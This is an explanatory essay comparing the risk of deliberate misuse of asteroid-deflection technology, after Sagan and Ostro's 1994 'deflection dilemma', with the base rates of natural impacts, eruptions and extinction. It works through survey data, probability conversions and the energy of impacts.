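# Can the chance that one person misuses a world-altering technology be compared with the chance of an asteroid catastrophe?

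## The comparison Sagan and Ostro made in 1994

Near-Earth asteroids are rocky or metallic bodies whose orbits around the Sun bring them close to Earth. Small ones arrive often and burn up in the atmosphere. A large one could darken the sky worldwide and end farming. Since 1967, engineers have proposed deflecting threatening asteroids, usually by setting off nuclear explosives beside them. In 1994, the American planetary scientists Carl Sagan of Cornell University and Steven Ostro of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that a system for doing this would be more dangerous than the asteroids.

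Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact during the next century at "one in a few thousand". They also wrote that "madmen exist and sometimes achieve the highest levels of political power". A technology that can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it, and they thought a catastrophe caused this way was probably more likely than one caused by a natural impact. Sagan (1994) called this problem the deflection dilemma in *Pale Blue Dot*, a book for general readers.

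Asteroid steering is one example of a planetary-scale capability, a technology whose deliberate use could kill a large share of humanity, wherever someone triggers it. For any such technology, we can ask how likely a person in control of it is to use it for mass killing within a century, and whether that likelihood can sensibly be compared with the rate of natural disasters of the same size.

Sagan and Ostro named the people they had in mind:

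- a Hitler or a Stalin
- a misanthropic sociopath
- a religious fanatic who wants to bring on the Day of Judgment
- a victim of ethnic violence seeking revenge
- technicians who are incompetent, or careless with the controls and safeguards

Sagan added a megalomaniac in pursuit of "greatness" and "glory", and someone suffering from "unusually severe testosterone poisoning". A dictator can order a space agency to act, whereas a lone fanatic would first have to get control of one, and neither text describes how. The term "single actor" covers both because it means one person whose decision is enough to put the capability to use, through an organisation or alone. The list omits industrialists, whom the political scientist Daniel Deudney added later in Open Forum's *Planet wars*, where he compared letting companies move asteroids to letting private firms develop the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

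### The argument in steps

Put in order, with a note on what stands behind each step, the reasoning is:

1. The chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact is one in a few thousand per century. (A number, from counts of craters and asteroids.)
2. A system that can deflect a dangerous asteroid can, with more effort, redirect a harmless one onto the Earth. (Engineering figures, but no probability.)
3. The telescopes, rockets and warheads this takes may spread to many nations within a few decades. (A rough date.)
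4. Some people would use the system for indiscriminate killing, and such people sometimes rule industrial states. (Two names, no number.)
5. No safeguard or treaty now in prospect is reliable enough to stop them. (No number.)
6. Therefore catastrophe through misuse is probably likelier than catastrophe through natural impact. (No number.)

Sagan and Ostro supported the second premise with some calculations. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids roughly a kilometre across, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to deflect it into the Earth. One candidate was 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect in 2070. But the full population was probably about 2,000. Sagan and Ostro estimated that once nearly all of them were catalogued, an attacker might need no more than a few years to find a suitable object, alter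 its orbit and make it hit the Earth. If that is right, opportunities for misuse would arise tens of thousands of times more often than natural catastrophes, and the limiting factor would be whether anyone was willing to take one. Whether an asteroid makes a usable weapon is a separate engineering question.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, and two examples are weak support for it. Hitler and Stalin show that a mass murderer can come to power, but not how often such a person would have this particular capability, want a disaster that spared nobody, or find staff to carry it out. Sagan and Ostro chose Hitler because he ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945, which suggests that the threat of retaliation would not have deterred him. But Sagan acknowledged that Hitler's subordinates did not carry out that order or the one to burn Paris. He responded with a thought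 experiment in which a totalitarian state is thriving instead of collapsing, its people obey without question, and the crew are told that the asteroid is already on its way and that they are secretly saving the Earth from it. He asked whether they would refuse. The scenario is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disobedience is guaranteed, but it doesn't help estimate how often people would obey.

### From years to centuries

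Impact rates usually come as an average interval, and the conversion to a chance per century is short. Sagan and Ostro took the interval between global impact catastrophes to be roughly 500,000 years. If such impacts arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance in any one year is 1 in 500,000. Over a century it is very nearly a hundred times that:

100 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%.

If an event happens on average once every *T* years, the exact chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*. This is almost the same as *n*/*T* for rare events, but *n*/*T* is too high for common ones. For example, an event with a 1% chance each year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century, while *n*/*T* gives 100%.

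This conversion lets us compare the different versions of the odds of a natural impact. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf gave another version in Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, where he reported Sagan's odds as about 1 in 10,000 for any 50-year period.

| Source | Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Ostro | Global catastrophe (asteroid of about 1.5 km) | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
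| Nautilus | Natural impact that would call for deflection | 500,000 years (implied) | 1 in 5,000 (implied) |
| Sagan | Civilisation-threatening impact (several hundred metres or more) | 200,000 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Sagan | Impact that kills much of the human population | 100,000 years (implied) | Almost 1 in 1,000 |
| Sagan | Impact of a body over 2 km, killing a significant fraction of humanity | 1 million years | 1 in 10,000 (implied) |

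(Sagan stated the 1 in 2,000 for the lifetime of a newborn baby, which is near enough to a century.)

Some of this spread comes from different assumptions about how large an asteroid must be to threaten civilisation. Smaller asteroids are more numerous, so a lower threshold gives a shorter interval between impacts. The "almost one in a thousand" is harder to explain. It appears in the sentence where Sagan asks whether misuse isn't more likely, and it refers to the death of much of the human population, for which his own interval of a million years gives 1 in 10,000 per century. He seems to have overstated the natural risk about tenfold. The error works against his argument, because a higher natural risk is harder for misuse to exceed. Estimates from current surveys have replaced all of these rates.

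Sagan and Ostro's second and more important slip was to mix time periods. They gave the impact risk per century, then said that misuse had "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities". Taken literally, this puts the chance of misuse in each single year well above 1 in 5,000, which would add up to more than 1 in 50 over a century. If they meant to compare like with like, the chance of misuse only has to exceed 1 in 500,000 a year, a threshold a hundred times lower. They probably intended this weaker claim, because Sagan used centuries for both risks when he made the same comparison.

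On the weaker reading, even a very small chance of misuse would make it the larger danger. Call anyone who has a working planetary-scale capability at a given time a holder. Let *E* be the number of holders and *P* the misuse rate, the chance per year that one holder misuses the capability. When *E* × *P* is small, it is about equal to the yearly chance that at least one holder does so. If every attempt succeeds, misuse is the larger danger whenever *E* × *P* is above 1 in 500,000. With ten holders, asteroids remain the larger danger only if each holder's chance of misuse is below 1 in 5 million a year. It is hard to see what could make anyone that confident in ten governments. But a low threshold is not evidence that *P* exceeds it, and Sagan and Ostro offered no estimate of *P*.

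### What the words cover

The impact figure is a collision frequency that astronomers estimate by counting craters and asteroids. Such a frequency, expressed per year or per person per year in a stated record, is called a base rate. Asteroid misuse has no cases to count, because nobody has ever steered an asteroid at the Earth. When Sagan and Ostro call its probability "much higher", they are expressing a credence, which is a degree of belief put as a probability. A credence can be based on a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, can set a premium for a new kind of ship from the losses of similar ships. Asteroid misuse has no settled reference class. Nuclear-armed leaders, all heads of state, and everyone who has ever planned a massacre would each give a different rate.

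A global catastrophe is also different from extinction. Sagan and Ostro set the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide, with an energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT. Their highly uncertain estimate was that it would kill 1.5 billion people, mostly through starvation and disease. That would be the worst event in recorded history, but most people then alive would have survived it. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs was 10 kilometres or more across, and Sagan expected one like it every hundred million years or so. That is about a 1 in a million chance per century, 200 times smaller than 1 in 5,000, so quoting 1 in 5,000 while picturing the end of the dinosaurs confuses two different events. The misuse side of the comparison needs the same care, because the candidate asteroid, 1991 OA, was only about 1 kilometre wide, which is below Sagan and Ostro's threshold.

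The distinction helps explain why they thought the comparison worth making. Spread over 500,000 years, 1.5 billion deaths average 3,000 a year, whereas tobacco killed about 3 million people a year in the early 1990s. By that measure, asteroids barely matter. Sagan and Ostro allowed that the destruction of civilisation might belong in a category of its own, however improbable, but said that one must then consider everything else in that category. They mentioned an airborne form of HIV, agents developed for biological warfare, and runaway feedbacks in global warming. Misuse of the asteroid defence itself also belonged in that category.

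Finally, misuse means deliberate use to cause mass death, so the careless technicians on the list do not fit. Sagan at first treated accidents separately, under "inadvertence". There he put the scheme of parking asteroids in Earth orbit for mining, and he recalled that less than a year before the Chernobyl disaster, a Soviet deputy minister had estimated the average wait for one there at a hundred thousand years. He then turned to madmen, but by the end of the passage he was listing the technicians with them. Chernobyl is a good reason to distrust confident estimates of rare accidents, but it is not evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder. The risks of accident and misuse can be added together when deciding whether to build the system. They still need separate evidence, and "madmen exist" supports only the risk of misuse.

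### Where the argument came from

Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises donors, traces the idea to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s, although Sagan often gets the credit for noticing the problem first (*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*; an SSSB is a small solar system body). In a 1964 book, which Deudney quotes in Open Forum, Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb": a captured asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres across, held in orbit as the "ideal deterrent system". It would take hours to bring down, so no enemy would need to fear a surprise attack. They also thought an attacker might escape retaliation, because the victims would struggle to tell the strike from a natural catastrophe. In the early 1980s, according to Sagan, some in the American weapons establishment warned that the Soviet Union might use asteroids for a first strike, a supposed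 plan known as "Ivan's Hammer", and there were suggestions that the United States should learn to do the same. All these schemes were for governments with war aims, and Sagan and Ostro's contribution was to ask about a user who had none.

Sagan and Ostro were responding to a series of meetings. Johnson (1995) recounts in *Preparing for Planetary Defense* that members of Congress told NASA in 1990 to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on intercepting them. The interception workshop met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The astronomer David Morrison, who led the group on detection, attended with a few colleagues. Morrison (2003) remembered weapons scientists planning to shoot down objects 4 metres wide, which the atmosphere already destroys. He also remembered Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, suggesting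 a weapon a million times more powerful than any yet developed. Sagan and Ostro complained that no one at the meeting had clearly stated that the technology might itself be dangerous.

Teller gave his view on that in an after-dinner speech at Los Alamos, which Morrison reproduces. He said that scientists could work on any technology "in the confidence that people will use it properly", and his evidence was that the holders of nuclear power had not misused it "in a truly major way". This is the reverse of the fourth premise, and it has the same weakness. Forty-seven years of nuclear weapons is too short a record to show whether the yearly chance of major misuse is 1 in 500 or 1 in 500,000.

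Most of the specialists disagreed with Teller about what to do. At Erice in Sicily, in April 1993, the participants agreed on a statement that many of them thought building and testing could wait until a specific threat appeared, because the technology would improve. They did not give misuse as a reason. Sagan and Ostro also advised waiting, but mainly because of the risk of misuse, and they repeated the warning in a letter to *Nature*, *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994). In *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, the journalist Tom Stevenson quotes them calling this risk a "category of danger that dwarfs that posed by the objects themselves".

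Concern about the asteroid case has since declined. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* concludes that Sagan overstated the danger, mainly because anyone able to move a large asteroid could build simpler weapons. The careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours had written that deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat to the Earth from space this century, but it revised its page in December 2024 to reflect those objections. The general argument had shifted to other technologies long before. By the turn of the century, writers on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were warning of mass destruction that required only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. They thought a private citizen could cause it, whereas Sagan's madman had to rule a state, or capture part of one, before he could do anything with an asteroid.

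## What the astronomical and geological records show

Nobody has witnessed a large asteroid hitting the Earth, so astronomers estimate how many large asteroids there are, including the ones they haven't found, and multiply by the chance that a typical one hits the Earth in a given year. They check the resulting rate against craters. For the total risk from natural disasters, including kinds nobody has thought of, the best evidence is how long humans have already survived.

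### From a count of asteroids to a rate of impacts

Telescopes miss asteroids that are faint, far away or hidden in the Sun's glare, and astronomers have to correct for that. Tricarico (2016), in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, did so for nine surveys. He generated about a million imaginary orbits and worked out, night by night, how likely the surveys were to spot an object on each. If the chance of spotting it on night *j* is η*ⱼ*, the chance of having spotted it at least once is

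*C* = 1 − (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)(1 − η₃)…

If the surveys have a 20% chance of detecting an asteroid on each of five nights, the chance *C* that they detect it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they have found ten asteroids of a given size on that kind of orbit, there are probably about fifteen (10 ÷ 0.67). Adding the estimates for every kind of orbit gives the whole population. Some orbits are much harder to search than others. For example, an asteroid whose year is close to a simple multiple of the Earth's can stay badly placed for observation for a long time.

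Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, worked through the rest of the calculation for asteroids at least 140 metres wide, the size that American law tells NASA to search for:

1. They generated 5 million imaginary asteroids, with orbits drawn from a population model.
2. They followed each one for 150 years with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's orbit calculator. Three hit the Earth.
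3. The chance per asteroid is therefore 3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion per year.
4. Surveys had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size by mid-2023. Published estimates of how complete the search was averaged 46%, which implies about 22,800 in total.
5. The impact rate is 22,800 × 4 in a billion, or about 9 in 100,000 per year.

Over a century, that comes to about 0.9%, or 1 in 110, for an impact somewhere on Earth.

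The estimated rate is imprecise because the simulation produced only three impacts. It was a semester project for six undergraduates, whose computers needed about 780 hours to run it. Nugent and colleagues point out that one impact fewer would have given 6 in 100,000 and one more would have given 12, but the uncertainty is wider than that. By the usual 95% standard, a count of three is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 impacts, which puts the rate between about 2 and 27 in 100,000.

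Other studies suggest that the true figure is in the lower part of that range. The estimates that Nugent and colleagues collected, going back to 1941, run from 1 to 50 in 100,000, but two of the most recent are both 4 in 100,000. The group behind their population model has since updated it in *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024). *NEOMOD 3* estimates that there are 20,000 ± 2,000 asteroids over 140 metres and that one hits Earth every 19,000 to 24,000 years, or about 1 in 200 per century.

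Most of the gap between the two results comes from the chance of impact per asteroid, which the Nesvorný group puts at a little over 2 in a billion. At that rate the students should have expected one or two impacts, so getting three was ordinary chance variation. Tricarico's average was also about 4 in a billion, but his population included vast numbers of much smaller objects.

### Which sizes match the catastrophe Sagan meant

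An asteroid 140 metres wide could devastate a region but is far too small to cause the catastrophe Sagan and Ostro described. Researchers generally treat anything under about 300 metres as having only local effects. According to Nugent and colleagues, an object of 140 to 200 metres might kill nobody if it came down over the ocean, while one near the top of that range has a small chance of affecting a million people if it hits a crowded region.

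Larger impacts can harm people everywhere, because dust and the soot from fires block sunlight. Enough dust would stop photosynthesis. Researchers can check their models of these effects only against stand-ins such as volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and the traces of ancient impacts, so estimated death tolls for kilometre-size asteroids are much less certain than the impact rates.

Estimating these rates requires knowing how big the asteroids are, but an ordinary telescope measures only brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look the same as a small pale one. Nesvorný and colleagues therefore combined more than 15,000 detections from the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona with infrared measurements of 428 asteroids, which show how reflective they are. They estimate that 830 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 kilometre, give or take 60, and that one hits on average every 570,000 to 660,000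 years, a chance of between 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 6,600 per century. Their model has become a standard starting point. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025), which forecasts what the Vera C. Rubin Observatory will discover, takes its near-Earth population from it.

Sagan and Ostro set their threshold at 1.5 kilometres. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) corrects the discoveries of four telescopes in Hawaii, South Africa and Chile for detection bias. Its totals imply that a little under half of the asteroids wider than 1 kilometre are also wider than 1.5. Impacts of that size should therefore happen roughly once every 1.4 million years, a chance of about 1 in 14,000 per century. That is about a third of the chance Sagan and Ostro used in 1994. Their threshold is a guess, though, and lowering it to 1 kilometre would remove most of the gap between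 the two estimates.

Still larger impacts are far rarer. Nesvorný and colleagues expect about 30 objects wider than 5 kilometres to hit Earth every billion years, a chance of about 1 in 330,000 per century. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a chance of 1 in 1.5 million per century for asteroids of 10 kilometres or more, like the one that ended the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

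Craters last far longer on the Moon than on the Earth, so lunar craters offer an independent test of the estimated impact rate. A 1-kilometre asteroid makes a lunar crater about 20 kilometres wide, and the Earth receives about 20 impacts for each one on the Moon. When Nesvorný and colleagues converted their impact rate into a rate of lunar cratering, the result fell between two standard curves that other researchers had drawn from crater counts. This supports their rate but doesn't settle it, because craters over 10 kilometres are so rare on the Moon's young surfaces that geologists have to count them on old ones, which may have been hit by a different population of asteroids.

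The method does worse for objects 10 metres wide, the one size at which people have watched impacts happen. The same model gives one impact about every 40 years, while fireball records suggest one every 10. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports published estimates for this size ranging from one every 2–3 years to one every 20–40. Nesvorný and colleagues suspect they overestimated how reflective the smallest asteroids are, because they had infrared data only for larger ones. If so, the error would not affect the rates for kilometre-size asteroids.

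### Why the coming century is safer than an average one

Astronomers know where most of the large asteroids are, but using a long-run impact rate means treating every asteroid as though it could be anywhere on its orbit.

An asteroid can hit the Earth only if their orbits nearly intersect and both bodies reach that point at the same time. Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023), in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years*, found 40 kilometre-size asteroids whose orbits come within about four times the Moon's distance of the Earth's orbit. Astronomers can usually calculate the timing for a century or two ahead, and none of the known kilometre-size asteroids is a threat in the next hundred years. After a few centuries, an asteroid's position can become so uncertain that it could be anywhere along its orbit, and astronomers can then estimate only the statistical rate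 of collisions.

For this century, the danger from large asteroids comes almost entirely from those that nobody has found. Ord calculates that if an average century has a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide, and surveys have found 95% of these asteroids, the next century's chance is 5% of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000. For asteroids over 10 kilometres wide, he puts the search at more than 99% complete and the chance of an impact below 1 in 150 million.

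The 95% figure is uncertain. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discoveries over 1 kilometre and estimates that 50 remain, which agrees with Ord. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* estimates that 88% have been found and cites two other studies that found 91% and 95.5%. A small change in the share found makes a proportionally large change in the share missing, and therefore in the risk. The chance of an impact in the coming century is 1 in 50,000 if 88% have been found and about 1 in 130,000 if 95.5% have.

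NASA has already listed more kilometre-size asteroids than the 830 that Nesvorný's group thinks exist. This is probably because most listed sizes are guesses based on brightness, so the list includes some pale asteroids that are smaller than a kilometre.

The undiscovered asteroids are mostly near the bottom of the size range. In the ATLAS study, the share of asteroids already found rises to 98% for objects of very roughly 3 kilometres and above. At Sagan and Ostro's threshold of 1.5 kilometres, the share is about 95%, which cuts the chance of an impact this century from 1 in 14,000 to roughly 1 in 300,000.

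Much less is known about smaller asteroids. As of August 2025, NASA had counted 11,373 over 140 metres and estimated that 14,000 remained to be found, which would make the search 45% complete. US law had set a target of 90% by 2020. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share found at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026). The ATLAS estimate is 36%, and for asteroids over about 100 metres, *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* gives only 26–34%. The search has therefore roughly halved the chance of an unforeseen regional disaster, but cut the chance of a global one by a factor of ten or twenty.

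Impact probabilities for individual asteroids also change as observations come in. Apophis, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, will pass close to the Earth in 2029, and for years astronomers could not exclude a collision on a later pass. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that radar measurements in March 2021 reduced the uncertainty in its 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few. That ruled out every remaining impact scenario, including one in 2068. Observations on a single day in 2020 ruled out all seven possible impacts of another asteroid, 2020 NK1, between 2086 and 2101.

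The estimated chance that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth can rise before it falls. At first, the asteroid might be anywhere in a wide band of possible positions, and the Earth takes up a small part of that band. As the band narrows, the Earth takes up a larger share until the band no longer includes it. ESA's list held 2,221 objects with some chance of impact at the start of December 2026, according to its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). One of them, 2026 WM3, was added in late November with a possible impact in 2045, and the probability of that impact was falling before the end of the month.

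The long-run impact rate is a frequency, while the figure for the coming century is a credence that draws on what astronomers know about particular asteroids. The figure for the coming century is the relevant one for deciding whether to build a deflection system now, and it strengthens Sagan and Ostro's argument. A chance of 1 in 120,000 per century is 1 in 12 million per year. With ten holders of the technology, natural impacts would be the larger danger only if each holder's misuse rate were below 1 in 120 million per year. On the 1994 figures, that threshold is 1 in 5 million.

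### Comets

Comets are harder to rule out. Many spend almost all their time beyond the outer planets, and one on its first recorded visit could arrive with very little warning. The European catalogue lists only 125 near-Earth comets, compared with more than 43,000 asteroids.

Comets are probably a small part of the long-run risk. *Early Bombardment of the Moon* (2023) estimates that about six comets wider than 10 kilometres have hit the Earth since the Solar System was 650 million years old. That averages one every 650 million years over the 3.9 billion years since then, or a chance of 1 in 6.5 million per century. The estimate depends heavily on how often comets fall apart before they can hit anything. Allowing for this reduced the expected number of impacts about sixfold for comets over 10 kilometres and 59-fold for those over 1 kilometre.

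Comets caused perhaps a fifth of the largest impacts in the past, but they now make up nearly all of the remaining risk at that size. This is because astronomers have almost ruled out an impact by a 10-kilometre asteroid this century, but cannot rule out one by a comet they have never seen.

### Very large volcanic eruptions

Large volcanic eruptions are probably more frequent than asteroid catastrophes, so they are a better benchmark for natural catastrophes in general. Like an impact, an eruption blocks sunlight by putting material high into the atmosphere. The best-known example is the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers once thought it almost wiped out humans, but more recent evidence makes that unlikely.

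Rougier and colleagues (2018) put the interval between eruptions on Toba's scale at 60,000 to 6 million years. That implies a chance of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century, a hundredfold range, whereas current estimates for kilometre-size asteroids agree to within about a third. The asteroid estimates agree more closely because astronomers can count asteroids that have yet to hit, while volcanologists have only the deposits of past eruptions, very few of which were this large.

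The death toll is just as uncertain. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people would starve if an eruption the size of Toba happened today. If it killed a large share of humanity, eruptions would be the main natural source of global catastrophic risk this century, and cataloguing asteroids does not reduce that risk.

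Flood basalts are eruptions in which lava pours out over hundreds of thousands of years. They probably contributed to three of the five mass extinctions of the past 500 million years, and they begin about once every 20 to 30 million years. The chance of one starting in a given century is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000, but most of the damage would come long after that century. Stars explode close enough to Earth to strip away much of the ozone layer only once every 250 to 500 million years.

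### What human survival rules out

Any list of hazards may leave something out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided the problem by asking what extinction rates are compatible with humans having lasted this long. Suppose that the chance of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ per year. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

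*P*(survival) = e^(−μ*t*).

The oldest widely accepted fossils of modern humans, from Ethiopia, are about 200,000 years old. If the annual extinction rate μ were 6.9 in 100,000, then μ*t* would be 13.8, and the chance of surviving this long would be e^(−13.8), or one in a million. The true rate is therefore almost certainly below about 1 in 14,000 per year. A less demanding standard is to reject any rate that gives survival less than a one in ten chance. That sets the limit at μ*t* = 2.3, which is a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year.

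Longer records give lower limits. A fossil from Morocco may push the origin of modern humans back to 315,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about 2 million years old. With the *Homo* record, the less demanding limit is 1 in 870,000 per year. Over a century, the limits are:

| Record | Length | Almost surely below | Probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 years | 1 in 140 | 1 in 870 |
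| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 years | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 8,700 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them. "Probably" here means that a higher rate would have made survival less likely than one in ten. This is not the same as a 90% probability that the rate is lower, which would also depend on which rates were plausible to begin with. The *Homo* record gives a tighter limit by using a looser definition of survival, which counts the genus as surviving even though the Neanderthals and several other species in it died out.

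The main objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can examine its own record, so on this view a long record of survival does not show that the risk was low. If developing science takes 200,000 years, every species that does the calculation will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer by modelling the step from early humans to "observers", meaning a species able to collect and analyse data on its own past. They then recalculate the limits, counting only histories in which that step comes before extinction. In their simplest version, the step has the same chance of happening each year. However small they make that chance, the limits less than double. The strictest limit rises from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000 per year.

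In a very dangerous world, the few species that become observers do so unusually early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear. Almost every species would die out before becoming observers, and the rare exceptions would take only about 1,000 years on average. Those observers would look back on a short record, so the long record humans see is evidence against such a world.

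Two other versions, in which the step becomes more likely over time or has several stages, give similar results unless the timing is nearly fixed. A fourth version assumes that observers take exactly τ years to appear. The likelihood then becomes e^(−μ(*t* − τ)). If τ is close to 200,000 years, the record of modern humans contains almost no information, and the objection succeeds.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this last version as implausible, since biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, a species would have a chance of e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, of lasting the required 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that observers might have appeared early. This is a good argument, but it relies on a judgement about how evolution works, which the fossil record of one species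 cannot settle. The limits are also consistent with extinction rates among other mammals and with the lifespans of other human species, where the bias is much weaker because nobody's existence depended on those species surviving.

The method also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that natural hazards are no more dangerous now than they were for early humans. This seems reasonable in most ways, because there are now billions of people spread across the continents. But air travel can spread a natural disease, and a society that depends on global trade for its food may cope worse with a loss of sunlight than scattered bands of hunters did. The method's limits on risk do not apply to weapons or other hazards that people create.

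They also cover only extinction. At today's estimated rates, about three asteroids wider than 1 kilometre should have hit the Earth during the 2 million years of *Homo*, and between zero and about thirty eruptions on Toba's scale should have occurred. Human survival through whatever did occur is good evidence that such events rarely cause extinction. It is almost no evidence of how often they kill a quarter of the population, the kind of catastrophe that Sagan and Ostro compared with misuse.

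### Natural rates per century

The "coming century" column takes account of asteroids that astronomers have already found and ruled out. The flood basalt figures are for the start of an eruption.

| Severity | Event | Average interval | Average century | Coming century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local or regional | Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000–24,000 years | 1 in 110 to 1 in 240 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 440 |
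| Possibly global | Eruption on Toba's scale | 60,000–6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | Same |
| Possibly global | Asteroid over 1 km | 570,000–660,000 years | 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 130,000 |
| Global, perhaps 1.5 billion deaths | Asteroid over 1.5 km | About 1.4 million years | 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Possible mass extinction | Flood basalt | 20–30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 | Same |
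| Possible mass extinction | Nearby exploding star | 250–500 million years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million | Same |
| Mass extinction | Asteroid over 10 km | 150 million years | 1 in 1.5 million | Below 1 in 150 million |
| Mass extinction | Comet over 10 km | About 650 million years | 1 in 6.5 million | Same |
| Human extinction | All natural causes (upper limit, 200,000-year record) | – | Almost surely below 1 in 140, probably below 1 in 870 | Same |
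| Human extinction | All natural causes (upper limit, *Homo* record) | – | Probably below 1 in 8,700 | Same |

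## Whether a means of deflecting asteroids can be turned into a weapon

The low rate of natural impacts helps Sagan and Ostro's argument only if someone could steer an asteroid into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder than steering one away, but not by "orders of magnitude". Their own example suggests the gap is much wider than they thought. Since 1994, NASA has tested deflection on a small asteroid, which gives engineers a measurement of the push to start from.

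### How much energy an asteroid carries

The energy of an impact is ½*mv*², where *v* is the speed and *m* is the mass. For a sphere of diameter *d* and density ρ, the mass is πρ*d*³/6. Take a density of 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre, which is the value that Makadia's team reports for the asteroid Didymos in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026), and Sagan and Ostro's typical impact speed of 20 kilometres per second. For an asteroid 300 metres wide:

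*m* = π × 2,600 × 300³ ÷ 6 = 3.7 × 10¹⁰ kg

*E* = ½ × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 20,000² = 7.4 × 10¹⁸ joules, or about 1,800 megatons of TNT.

| Diameter | Mass | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 37 million tonnes | 1,800 megatons |
| 1 km | 1.4 billion tonnes | 65,000 megatons |
| 1.5 km | 4.6 billion tonnes | 220,000 megatons |
| 2 km | 11 billion tonnes | 520,000 megatons |

The largest bomb ever exploded released about 50 megatons, and Sagan put the world's nuclear arsenal in 1994 at roughly 10,000 megatons. A 300-metre asteroid could therefore destroy a region, and a 2-kilometre one carries about fifty times the energy of that arsenal. A loosely packed asteroid would have little more than half the energy shown in the table, which probably explains most of the difference between the table and Sagan and Ostro's figure of 100,000 megatons for a 1.5-kilometre asteroid.

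Christian Ruhl's table in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* (another edition of *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*) overstates the energy of asteroids under 500 metres by a factor of about a thousand or more, which makes small asteroids look like planetary-scale weapons. Ruhl's argument doesn't depend on this error.

Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation is also very hard to move.

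### What it would take to move 1991 OA

Alan Harris of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, Sagan and Ostro calculated the figure of 60 megatons for 1991 OA, which they expected to come within 4.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit in 2070. The plan was to set off a series of nuclear explosions beside the asteroid, each of 20 megatons or less, and measure its orbit after each one. It used several explosions instead of a single large one because an asteroid's gravity is so weak that a sudden change in velocity of more than about 1 metre per second would break it apart.

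A current listing, *6491 (1991 OA)*, gives the asteroid's width as 475 metres to 1.06 kilometres. Under the assumptions above, an impact would release 7,000 to 78,000 megatons. That would be an enormous disaster, but the whole range is below Sagan and Ostro's 100,000-megaton threshold for a global catastrophe.

An asteroid heading for the Earth's centre will miss if a defender shifts its arrival point by a little more than the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. An attacker who wanted to hit the Earth with 1991 OA would have to close a gap of 4.5 million kilometres, 700 times as far.

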